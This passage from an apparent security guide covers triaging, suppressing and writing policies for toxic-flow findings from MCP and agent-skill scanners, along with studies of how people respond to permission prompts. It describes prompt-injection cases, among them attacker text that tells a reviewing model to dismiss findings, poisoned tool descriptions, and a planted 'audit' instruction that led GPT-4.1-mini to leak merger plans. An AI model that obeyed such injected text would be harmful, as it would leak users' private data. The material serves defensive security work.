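The experiment also points to a better way of reducing false reports, which is to give the scanner better evidence. Zha and colleagues left the filters on but switched off the step that extracts the relevant code for each tool. SCAN-MCP then produced 215 reports, of which analysts confirmed only 46, none of them tool chains. With the step restored, it produced fewer reports, and analysts confirmed nearly three times as many. The extracted code improved both precision and recall, whereas the filters improved precision but reduced recall. The owner of an agent setup can similarly gather more evidence by going through the six checks that need no attack before deciding which findings to hide.

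### Agreement between scanners

No one has tested whether keeping only the findings that two or more scanners agree on helps with toxic flows, but the results for agent skills are discouraging.

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines over a skill's files. A static checker matches patterns in the skill's code and text. SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to judge the skill's instructions and the powers it requests. Together, the scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 29,153 (82%) were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. Agreement was barely better than chance, with Cohen's kappa below 0.09 for every pair of scanners (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

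Requiring two scanners to agree would shorten the list from 35,600 skills to 6,447, but it would drop most of the skills that the registry's final verdict labels "malicious". That verdict comes from a language model that is given the scanners' results, and it was "malicious" for 206 skills. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, the static checker 26 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag. The other 156 had 190 flags in total, so at most 34 of them had more than one, and the rule would drop at least 122.

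The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. Antivirus engines recognize malicious code in the bundled files. SkillSpector mostly reports that a skill requests too much authority or doesn't disclose what it does. It flagged 75% of the skills with a "suspicious" verdict but only 7% of the malicious ones. If a scanner doesn't check for a problem, its lack of a warning is no reason to doubt another scanner's warning.

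The verdicts in that study were automated, whereas *After the Party* compared scanners with human judgement. Its three scanners, again a language-model scanner, a static checker and VirusTotal, disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Two annotators, who did not see the scanners' results, labelled 180 skills sampled from a pool of 276 whose files could be matched exactly to the version the registry had scanned. Weighting their labels to represent the pool suggests that about 107 of the 276 raised a definite concern that deserved human review.

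| Flagged by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% |
| Static checker | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |
| Any of the three | 57% | 65% |

The last row is calculated from the study's other figures. A reviewer who read every skill flagged by any scanner would find only slightly more skills that deserved review than the language-model scanner finds alone, with noticeably more false alarms. The reviewer would still miss about a third of the skills that deserved review, because 24% of the unflagged skills did too. These figures come from a small pool and use a broad idea of "concern", so they shouldn't be read as rates for malicious skills.

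Agreement between scanners could be misleading for toxic flows if they rely on the same evidence. Two scanners that read tool descriptions might both mistake `send_report` for a public sink because of the word "send", so their agreement would add almost no evidence. Agreement means more when the evidence is different, for example when a scanner reads the description and a tester watches where the data goes.

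### Repository context

More context can greatly change the results, at least for skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills for *Context Matters* and found the same lack of agreement between scanners. Five scanners all examined 27,111 skills, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Exactly one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five flagged 33.

The researchers then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious alongside the software project they came from. They randomly sampled 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository, using skills that both Cisco's skill scanner and their own language-model analyzer rated high-risk. For each pair, a language model used parts of the skill's instructions, the project's README file and up to three other files to assess whether the skill suited the project and whether the project looked malicious. Only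 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. The analysis cost about $24 for 3,000 pairs.

Some of the other 99.48% of warnings may have been correct, because the 15 include only cases in which the skill matched its project and the project looked suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into an honest project might not meet that definition. Another 121 pairs scored poorly because the skill had little connection to its repository or the project was immature, but Holzbauer and colleagues did not count them as suspicious for that reason.

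The manual check also covered only 18 repositories, all of which two reviewers judged benign. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to 15%, or more than 400 of the 2,887 pairs. The study did not measure how many real threats it dismissed by using the extra context, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a respectable-looking repository.

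This kind of context can't rule out a toxic flow, because a toxic flow doesn't need a malicious tool. GitHub's official MCP server would easily pass a repository check, yet Invariant Labs' attack went through it. The context that could justify dismissing a TF001 finding is in the owner's setup, such as the scope of a token. Still, the study suggests that gathering context for every finding in a report can be practical.

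### A language model's second opinion

Language models can remove many false candidates when most of the list is false. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* on 22 Java projects with 54 known vulnerabilities. Their program, GONDAR, started with 8,262 places where the code does something risky, such as running a command or opening a file. Ordinary program analysis removed most of these, for instance because they received only constant values or no input could reach them. GPT-5 then read the code around many of the rest and rejected 500 more.

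The final list had 383 places and included 52 of the 54 vulnerabilities. A reader would have had about 7 places to check per real vulnerability, down from 153. The program analysis lost the other two vulnerabilities because it couldn't follow certain indirect calls, and GPT-5 lost none. Six other models gave similar results, keeping 50 to 52 vulnerabilities. Two established code checkers, CodeQL and SpotBugs, kept only 14 and 20.

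GPT-5's instructions probably explain much of this. It could reject a place only if it found concrete evidence that an attack was impossible, such as a check that stops harmful values. If it was unsure, the place stayed on the list. Fleischer and colleagues accepted that most of the remaining places would be false alarms, because a vulnerability removed at this stage would never be tested.

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, come closest to testing a second check on toxic flows. They wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from an untrusted source reaches or causes a sensitive tool call. In the other half, the agent may use both a tool that reads untrusted text and a sensitive tool, but the text neither reaches nor causes the sensitive call.

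They first tried FIDES, an existing system that treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence that data has passed along it. It flagged 108 of the 200 real flows and 106 of the 200 others, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so its flags carried almost no information. A TF001 finding also indicates only that data could travel along a path, which is a poor guide to whether any did.

Cai and colleagues' own program, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a completed run. It looks for the source's text, or a paraphrase of it, in the tool call. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source's text had been replaced by something neutral. NeuroTaint caught 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Cai and colleagues then had another language model review those 203 cases.

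| Reviewer | Real flows kept, of 187 | False alarms kept, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 126 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 |

NeuroTaint's list was already 92% correct, so a reviewer had few false alarms to remove and many real flows it could wrongly discard, the reverse of the Java case. The weakest reviewer made a bad trade, discarding 61 real flows to remove 16 false alarms, while the strongest discarded 8 real flows. Before adding a reviewer, an owner should have a rough idea of how many findings are false.

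These numbers have two limitations. The reviewers had to decide whether the agent's action was unsafe enough to block, so some of the "lost" flows were disagreements about harm. All four models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026, which would probably lose fewer flows.

### Using a model to triage toxic flows

The most useful design for toxic flows may be one that leaves the verdict to a person. GitHub describes a triage agent that its Security Lab built for alerts from CodeQL. Many of the alerts concern workflows, the automated jobs that run when something happens in a repository. The agent works through a series of small tasks:

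1. It collects facts about the alert, such as which events start the workflow, what permissions it has and whether someone has disabled it. It must give the file and line number for each claim about the code.
2. It compares the facts with a list of common reasons for false positives. For example, a workflow that runs without special permissions gives an attacker little to gain.
3. It writes a report on each alert that survives, and checks the report for gaps and contradictions.
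4. It opens an issue with the evidence, and a person decides.

The Security Lab uses separate tasks because models often skip steps when a single prompt asks for everything. It found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way within a few months, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5. It did not have the model try any exploits. GitHub doesn't report how many real vulnerabilities the agent dismissed, so the agent's recall is unknown.

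The facts this agent collects closely match what an owner needs to know about a toxic flow. The events that start a workflow show whether an outsider can trigger it, just as an issue tracker's permissions show who can write what the owner's agent reads. The workflow's permissions correspond to the scope of that agent's token. A model could gather these facts for every finding, supporting each with a setting or log entry, and the owner could then go through the six checks much faster. As with GONDAR, the model should recommend dismissal only when it can identify what blocks the flow, not when the flow merely seems unlikely.

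The triage agent can also read the reasons people gave for dismissing earlier alerts and apply them to new ones. This saves work when a project has a safeguard that the scanner doesn't recognize, but the agent would also repeat any mistake in those reasons. For example, if an owner had dismissed one finding because of GitHub's Lockdown mode, the agent might have dismissed every similar finding before the flaw in that mode became known.

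A reviewing model may also have to read text written by the attacker, in a log or a tool description, and that text could contain instructions to call the finding harmless. The reviewer should therefore have as few tools as possible. When assessing alerts, the models in GitHub's agent had only basic tools for fetching and searching files.

Some products add a model's assessment to findings without hiding any of them. GitLab's *SAST False Positive Detection Flow* examines findings from static code scans and adds a badge, an explanation and a score for how likely each finding is to be false. GitLab advises security professionals to review the results. The automatic check covers only findings graded critical or high, so an error in the severity grade also affects whether a finding is checked.

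An owner can estimate how many real findings any filter removes by checking a random sample of what it removed. Of the reports removed in SCAN-MCP's case, 12% were real, so a sample of 20 would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Even if a sample contains no real findings, the filter may still have removed some. For example, if a filter removes 400 findings and the owner checks 60 without finding a real one, up to about 5% of the removed findings, or 20, could still be real.

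## How to suppress findings and write a policy file

A filter removes findings by a general rule, often before anyone has read them. A suppression is for a finding that an owner has read and decided to accept. It makes the scanner hide that finding in later scans or stop failing a build over it. Owners usually keep suppressions in a policy file, stored with the code, which sets what the scanner blocks, warns about or ignores. Most suppressions hide more than the one finding their author meant to hide, and with toxic flows they can hide additional findings over time without anyone editing the file.

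### From one finding to a whole issue code

The narrowest suppressions cover one finding, for a stated reason, until a set date. Batoi's *Policy Files* documents them for its scanner MCP Audit, which is not the open-source mcp-audit. The sample entry suppresses rule MCP080 for the tool `local-debug-tool`, gives the reason "Allowed only in the local sandbox", and expires on 31 December 2026. Batoi also asks for an owner, though the sample has no field for one. The entry identifies the finding only by rule and tool, so if someone rewrote the tool and the same rule found a new problem, the entry would presumably hide that too.

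Snyk has similar fields for its ordinary code and dependency scans. One example in its documentation silences a file from the curl library until January 2031, with the reason "patched file". An expiry date that far away is of little use in an agent setup, which may have different servers by next month.

Whitelisting a tool covers every issue the scanner might find in it. Invariant Labs describes the effect under code X002: "It will now show in green even if issues are detected." Someone who skims the report for red lines will think the tool is clean. An example from the software company Stytch shows that the `whitelist` command took the tool's name and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if the text does, so the exemption was probably meant to end when the tool's description changed. The command also added the entry to a global whitelist unless the user included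 `--local-only`. The May 2026 README of Snyk Agent Scan no longer lists the command, so owners who relied on it should check what their current version does with the old entries.

Some exemptions cover a whole server. Cisco shows how to do this in DefenseClaw, its security layer for agents, with a rule that lowers the severity of calls from one internal MCP source and allows them. Because the rule matches the source rather than a list of tools, it also applies to any tools added to the server later.

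Scanners that read source code usually let users suppress a finding with a comment on the offending line. In *mcp-triage*, an open-source scanner whose version 0.5.0 came out in October 2026, `# mcp-triage: ignore[MCP102]` silences one rule on one line. Without the code in brackets, the comment silences every rule on that line, which would include any the maintainers add later. *trustmcp* uses the same convention and also accepts the comment on the line above. Its documentation warns against silencing findings that nobody has looked at.

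The trouble with these comments is that whoever writes the code can write them, and when an owner is vetting someone else's server, that is the very person under suspicion. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) documents this weakness in ai-deep-sast, a Cisco program built on the code checker Semgrep. The program reports the line `return eval(data)`, but not the same line followed by `# nosemgrep`, and its reports give no count of what such comments hid. Another program, raptor, tells Semgrep to disregard them. An owner who is checking a stranger's code should do the same. (A toxic flow has no line to put a comment on, so this method doesn't apply to TF001 at all.)

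A baseline is a saved scan result. Later scans report only findings that aren't in it, so a team can start using a scanner without first dealing with everything it finds. *mcp-triage* stores a fingerprint of each finding, so a finding that moves to another line doesn't count as new. But a baseline also hides findings that nobody has judged, and it doesn't record a reason or a responsible person for each one. If a malicious server was already installed when the team saved the baseline, later scans won't report the findings already recorded for that server. Batoi recommends reviewing baselines regularly and shrinking them over time.

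In mcp-audit, the `--severity-threshold` option determines which findings fail the build and also hides those below the threshold, so a team that sets it to high won't see medium findings. These include TOXIC-007, the pair closest to the GitHub exploit of May 2025. *mcp-triage* lets a team lower the grade of a single rule instead, which keeps the finding in the report even if it no longer fails the build.

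Ignoring an issue code removes that kind of finding from every scan. Agent Scan has an option to do this in automated builds, although the May 2026 README doesn't list it and shows only the `--ci` mode for such builds. Because TF001 covers all data leak flows, a team that ignores it because of one harmless flow won't be alerted to any others, including those introduced later. The newer `snyk agent-scan` command reports risk indicators instead of codes, so an ignore list written for the old output would have nothing to match.

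Presets change many rules at once. Cisco's *Scan Policies* describes three for the company's skill scanner: strict, balanced (the default) and permissive. According to Cisco's *Advanced Features*, strict treats 6 kinds of hidden configuration file as harmless, balanced 35 and permissive more than 83. Permissive also turns off some rules, including the generic one for indirect prompt injection, and lowers the grade of certain findings. Cisco recommends it for trusted internal skills, but a skill that a colleague wrote in good faith can still read public web pages where an attacker may have planted text.

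Lists in a custom policy file for this scanner replace the preset's lists instead of adding to them. If a team adds one harmless file name to the balanced preset without copying the other 35, it will get more warnings and soon notice the mistake. The same mistake in a list of things to look for, such as words that hint at data theft, would produce fewer warnings, which the team might not notice.

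When a rule produces the same false positive across many projects, fixing the rule is better than suppressing its findings. An early version of *mcp-triage* reported 931 high-severity findings on public servers. `pattern.exec(line)`, a harmless JavaScript text search, caused 77% of the warnings about running code. The maintainers fixed the rule and added a test to keep the error from returning. Otherwise, every affected project would have needed its own suppressions, and some would have stayed in place after the error was fixed.

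### What happens to suppressions over time

There don't seem to be any studies of suppressions in toxic-flow scanners, but researchers have studied them in code checkers. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, examined 1,873 suppression comments in ten open-source Python projects and found that 952 of them (50.8%) no longer suppressed any warnings. Typically, someone had fixed the underlying problem and left the comment in place. In 99 cases, the comment used the rule name `broad-except`, which the checker's developers had since changed. An ignore list that names toxic-flow codes has the same problem when the vendor changes those codes.

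A suppression that currently hides no warnings can start hiding them again. Hu and colleagues traced the histories of suppressions and found 59 that came to hide additional warnings, at least 184 in total. Six of the 59 had hidden nothing just before that. In one project, a comment at the top of a file hid 3 warnings when a developer added it and later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute. Whole-file comments accounted for 34 of the 59 cases and single-line comments for only 4, although single-line comments were about ten times as common in the projects' latest versions. In 36 cases, someone other than the person who wrote the suppression introduced the new warnings.

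Suppressed warnings are not always false positives, and estimates of the share that are vary widely. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 Java projects that used the checkers FindBugs or SpotBugs. They read the code behind 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 from code comments, and classed 5% of the first group and 4% of the second as false positives. Hu and colleagues, who relied largely on developers' and students' own explanations, put the share at 34%.

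Most of that difference may come from how false positives are defined. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings that matched the checker's pattern but rested on an assumption that didn't hold in that code. Adding these to the false positives gives 45% and 38%. They also classed 27% and 34% as correct warnings that the developers had put off fixing, which matters more to anyone inheriting a list of suppressions.

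The longest record comes from security monitoring. Sigma rules search computer logs for signs of an attack, and when a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion for the harmless case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, analyzed nine years of changes to the main public collection. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Estimating survival in a way that accounts for exclusions still in place, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 86.7% lasted at least three years. (Their program for spotting exclusions was right about 83% of the time, judged against one author's labels.)

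They suggest that people usually review a rule because it has fired, so an exclusion that stops it from firing also removes the occasion for review. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only protection against a technique as on rules backed up by others. Many would also be easy to exploit, since an attacker without special privileges could match 64% of the excluded file paths by choosing a suitable file name.

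### Why an accepted flow may not stay acceptable

A developer can tie the suppression of a code defect to something fairly stable. Snyk's code scanner, for example, gives each finding an identifier to which the developer can attach an ignore. If the code stays the same, the decision to ignore the finding usually still holds. But a toxic flow depends on a combination of tools and what they can reach, and any of these can change while the accepted entry in the policy file stays the same.

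The most obvious change is a new server. The table uses the earlier four-server setup of filesystem, fetch, GitHub and Slack, which has 504 flows, and adds an issue tracker with two tools in each role. It shows how many flows different suppressions would hide.

| What the suppression names | Flows hidden with four servers | Flows hidden with the issue tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Three exact tools, one in each role | 1 | 1 |
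| One tool that only reads private data | 56 | 90 |
| The whole Slack server | 294 | 486 |
| TF001 | 504 | 990 |

An owner who had exempted Slack would now be hiding 192 more flows without having made any decision about them. With a baseline, the next scan reports the 486 new combinations if the scanner saved the original 504, but it may report nothing if the scanner saved a single TF001 finding for the whole setup. An owner can check which the scanner does by adding a harmless server with tools in all three roles to a copy of the setup and scanning again.

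mcp-audit does report new servers, but only at its lowest grade, "info". A team that has set its threshold to high won't see that report. It would still see a new pair graded high or critical, but not a new TOXIC-007.

A tool's description can also change after the owner has accepted a flow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a case in which a security team approves a server and, weeks later, an attacker takes it over. The attacker then changes the description of `read_file` to include instructions for stealing data. MCP has no built-in way for the agent program to check that a tool is still the one the team approved.

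Wider credentials are the hardest change to notice. Suppose an owner accepts the GitHub flow because the agent's token covers only public repositories, and a colleague later extends the token to private ones to fix an unrelated problem. The tools, their descriptions and the number of flows stay the same, so a scanner that works from the tool list would produce an identical report. The accepted entry would now hide a flow that can leak private data.

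Two scans of an unchanged setup may disagree. Zha and colleagues warn that when a provider updates the language model behind a scanner like theirs, the scanner can infer different links between tools and report different findings. A finding may therefore appear or disappear relative to a flow baseline even though the underlying flow hasn't changed.

### What to record with an acceptance

An owner accepts a flow based on certain facts, and the acceptance should end when any of them changes. The conditions to record are therefore the facts the owner checked before accepting the flow.

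| Recorded with the acceptance | Change that ends it | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tools and servers | A different tool takes over a role | A listed tool starts behaving differently |
| Hash of each tool's description and parameters | The server sends a new description | New code behind the old description |
| Server version | An update | Code that the server downloads while running |
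| Scope of each credential | A wider token | More sensitive data within the same scope |
| Settings and model that the reason relies on | Someone turns off Lockdown mode, or the model changes | A flaw in the setting itself |
| Responsible person and expiry date | The person leaves, or the date passes | Anything that goes wrong before then |

The third row is there because a description can stay the same while the program behind it changes. *MCP-38* gives the example of a server that loads its main code from an outside network, where an attacker replaces the files. The date is for changes that no scanner can observe, such as someone opening a Slack channel to a customer.

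*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the common advice that agent programs should store a hash of each tool's description when they first register the tool, and alert the user if the description changes. mcp-audit's `pin` command records SHA-256 hashes of the servers' configuration as a trusted state, and later scans report any change as a high-severity finding. However, mcp-audit normally reads only the configuration files. It fetches the live descriptions when the user adds `--connect` to a scan, but the documentation lists no such option for `pin`, so the hashes may not cover what a running server sends to the agent.

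A hash that changes when the setup hasn't would end every acceptance at every scan, just as the change warnings in AppSec Santa's audit fired on every server. Before relying on a hash, the owner should scan the same setup twice and compare the results. If the hashes differ only because of field order or spacing, the program can standardize the text before hashing it. It should still hash all the text that the model reads, since an attacker could use any part left out.

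The Sigma record suggests setting an early review date. Of the exclusions that maintainers removed, they removed 52% within six months and 76% within a year, and almost none after about two years. If an acceptance comes up for review after 90 days, the reviewer will probably still remember the reason for it. The scanner should also list entries that no longer match anything. Pylint, the checker in the Python study, has an option for this, but it is off by default. Joelsson (2025) replies in *RFR* to a proposal for a similar warning in the Java compiler.

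How often an acceptance should lapse also depends on the reason for it. Some reasons concern only the flow's own tools, for example that the last tool accepts nothing but a number, and these still hold when a new server is added. Other reasons concern the whole setup, such as "no other tool can read anything private" or "only our staff can write here", and a single new server can make them false. Acceptances based on the whole setup should therefore lapse whenever the list of servers changes.

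### A policy for the four-server setup

The policy below covers three flows in the example setup. It is pseudo-configuration, so no existing scanner would accept it as written, and the Slack tool names are invented.

```
default: warn

github-leak
  untrusted content:  GitHub, the 4 tools that read issues and comments
  private data:       GitHub, the 3 tools that read repositories
  public sink:        GitHub, the 5 tools that write or post
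  action:             block

slack-leak
  untrusted content:  Slack, read_channel and read_thread
  private data:       Slack, read_channel and read_thread
  public sink:        Slack, post_message and reply
  action:             accept until 2027-03-05, then warn
  reason:             one customer's staff are the only outsiders
                      who can put text into this Slack
  owner:              head of support
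  lapses if:          a tool description, the server version,
                      the token's scope or the list of servers changes

web-leak
  untrusted content:  fetch
  private data:       filesystem, the 4 tools that read files
  public sink:        fetch
  action:             warn
```

The three entries cover 60, 8 and 4 flows. The other 432 fall under the default and produce a warning. Changing the default to "ignore" would alter only one word in the file, but the scanner would no longer report those 432 flows or any that a new server added.

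Now the owner connects the issue tracker, which raises the total to 990. None of the 486 new flows matches an entry, because the entries name exact tools, so all of them produce warnings. (A real scanner would group them.)

The Slack acceptance must lapse because the list of servers has changed. No other condition would have triggered this, since Slack's tools, descriptions, version and token are all unchanged. The head of support investigates and finds that the tracker posts every new ticket in a Slack channel that the agent reads. Anyone who can file a ticket can now put text into Slack, so the stated reason for accepting the flow is false. The owner could turn that posting off and accept the flow again, or leave it as a warning.

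The GitHub entry can stay, since an outdated block is somewhat inconvenient but doesn't expose anything. It needs extending, though, because a stranger's ticket could now lead the agent to read a private repository and open a public pull request, and the block doesn't cover the 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 flows of this kind. The web entry needs no change because it never hid any findings.

Acceptances tied to the list of servers lapse even when the owner adds a harmless server, such as a calculator. An owner with 50 such acceptances would have to renew them all at once, and might approve them without reading. This is another reason to accept few flows, and to tie an acceptance to the server list only when the reason for it depends on the whole setup.

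### Policies that also restrict the agent

The effect of "block" in this policy depends on the program that reads the file. A scanner can only fail a build. That may keep a risky configuration from reaching colleagues, but an agent already running on a developer's laptop keeps all its tools. Batoi's policy check, for example, returns a pass, a warning or a failure, even though its policy file has lists with the misleading names `blocked_tools` and `restricted_paths`, which sound like limits on the agent.

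Suppressing a finding doesn't reduce the risk. In the invented figures used earlier for ranking, the web flow's expected loss would still be $3,000 a year if the finding were hidden. A control that stopped half of the successful attacks would reduce that loss to $1,500, even if the scanner still reported the flow.

Snyk's scanner, Agent Scan, once included both a scan command and a proxy command. Invariant Labs described `mcp-scan scan` as a check that runs only when someone starts it, and `mcp-scan proxy` as a layer that monitors traffic between agents and tools and can prevent attacks. The May 2026 README lists no proxy command.

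*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a layer built to let an agent use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without getting every tool they offer, which might include one that deletes all messages. The layer checks the server's identity and permits only tools on a closed list for that server. If the server adds a tool, the agent can't call it until someone puts it on the list. A server-wide exemption like the one for DefenseClaw would cover the new tool automatically.

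Blocking a tool outright also stops its legitimate uses. A toxic flow is a combination, so a policy can instead block the tool only when using it would complete that combination. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule that lets the agent read any data, but blocks emails to outsiders once the agent's context contains both untrusted and sensitive data. Across five trials with a planted instruction, the agent tried to send such an email six times, and the rule blocked every attempt.

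Without enforcement, the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. Its policy against leaking data existed only as written instructions, and the attacker's text, presented as a compulsory audit, overrode them. The tests used one older model and a handful of runs, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. The rule also increased the average running time from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, and it would block a legitimate email to a customer if the agent had already read a web page and a confidential file.

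An enforced policy isn't necessarily safer because the user wrote it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who were not software professionals. Some wrote their own rules for what an agent could do, and these rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either of two alternatives, one of which asked people to approve actions as they came up. Most of the rules people wrote told the agent to ask, and participants had approved most of the overreaching actions that went through. A policy file full of "ask" rules mostly postpones decisions until the user is busy with something else.

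Exemptions matter more in a program that restricts the agent than in one that only reports. When a scanner wrongly ignores a flow, the owner misses a warning, but the setup's other protections still work. A DefenseClaw rule that allows calls from an internal server can let through a call that DefenseClaw would otherwise have stopped. Such a rule needs to lapse under the same conditions as an accepted flow, and probably needs an earlier expiry date.

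## Whether people act on the warnings

Blocks, acceptances and expiry dates all depend on someone reading the findings and deciding what to do. As of December 2026, nobody has published a study of what people do after a toxic-flow scanner warns them. There are records of a few individual cases, some figures on how maintainers respond to confirmed flaws, and much better evidence on how people respond when an agent asks for permission to act.

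### The few direct records

The best-documented response to a scan report is the triage record in which Kassis and colleagues rejected all 33 critical findings about their library of research skills. They also ask users to verify any finding against the skill before acting on it. Even a team that takes the warnings seriously can fall behind on triage. The next report, four weeks later, had 171 more findings, and they released the report before triaging it.

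skills.sh's *snyk-agent-scan-compliance* (2026) is a skill with 5,100 installs that helps authors clear alerts from Snyk's scanner by restructuring their skills' text. Some authors evidently do react to the warnings. But new wording can satisfy a scanner while the skill goes on doing the same thing, so a drop in alerts isn't good evidence of a drop in risk.

More is known about the people who maintain MCP servers. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. Maintainers gave 62.3% of them a high-priority fix, answered another 17.0% without fixing them, and did not respond to 5.7%. Shi and colleagues still call the response generally slow and inadequate. A fix can also be incomplete. After a report about a server that converts web pages to text, a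 contributor added a check on the addresses the server would fetch, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and attackers could get around it.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes 68 security advisories that researchers sent to server authors over about ten weeks. Some authors patched within 24 hours, and others didn't respond for weeks. A few had abandoned their code while copies were still running on the internet. Most of the server authors were individuals, and many had no published contact for security reports, a gap that *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) also mentions.

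These maintainers were told about specific flaws in code they could change. The *MCP-in-SoS* researchers gave them the file, the line number and a working exploit. A scanner gives the owner of an agent setup an untested prediction about tools that other people wrote, so owners probably act on a smaller share of the warnings they receive.

### What people do with permission prompts

The best numbers come from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks the user to approve or refuse a command or file change. A prompt interrupts the work and the user has to answer it, whereas a scanner's finding can sit in a report indefinitely. But in both cases, someone busy with another task has to judge a risk that usually comes to nothing.

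According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers have to plant some among the ones people review.

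Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), though Willison notes that it would not have prevented the other 11%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often it recurs without consequence. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. They also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces prompts. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate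 is too low to suggest careful review unless these factors distorted it greatly.

People describe their own habits more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

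Nearly all survey respondents (98.1%) were also more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible for a single action, but the first two steps of a TF001 flow are usually reads. Someone with these habits would approve two of the three steps with little scrutiny and then have to recognize the danger from the third.

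### Judging a whole flow

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to toxic flows, tested whether people can recognize that danger. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the user had ruled out sending anything except totals.

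Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| All of that, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
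| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface showed reviewers, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor, but it did not label this a violation. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence improved results by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this gain may not be real. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two interfaces.

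Half the requests in this study were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, moving from the first interface to the last would stop about 31 more unsafe actions per 10,000 requests. It would also block about 578 more legitimate actions, or about 19 for each additional unsafe action stopped. People who see unsafe requests so rarely would probably also pay less attention than these volunteers did during a 20-minute session.

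### Wrong warnings and unwelcome fixes

In 2018, engineers at Google wrote that they count a code checker's warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer who sees it takes no positive action. This definition avoids arguments about whether the warning was technically correct, and it makes the people who write the checks responsible for making them useful.

Google's definition works less well for toxic flows because it counts every ignored finding as a false positive, whatever the reason. An owner may ignore a finding because it is wrong, or because it is right but the only available fix is to give up a useful tool. Suppose a team acts on 25 of 100 findings, ignores 40 that are wrong, and ignores 35 that are right because fixing them would mean giup the GitHub server. By Google's definition, 75% are false positives. Better role labels could remove the 40 wrong findings but not the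 35 correct ones, which need a less disruptive fix.

Wrong warnings are common enough to explain why people ignore many of them. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, while two other marketplaces flagged 23.0% and 6.0%. Someone who avoided every flagged skill on ClawHub would lose nearly half the catalogue. Munene, a scanner author, believes that "a tool that cries wolf gets muted". This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the results on prompts.

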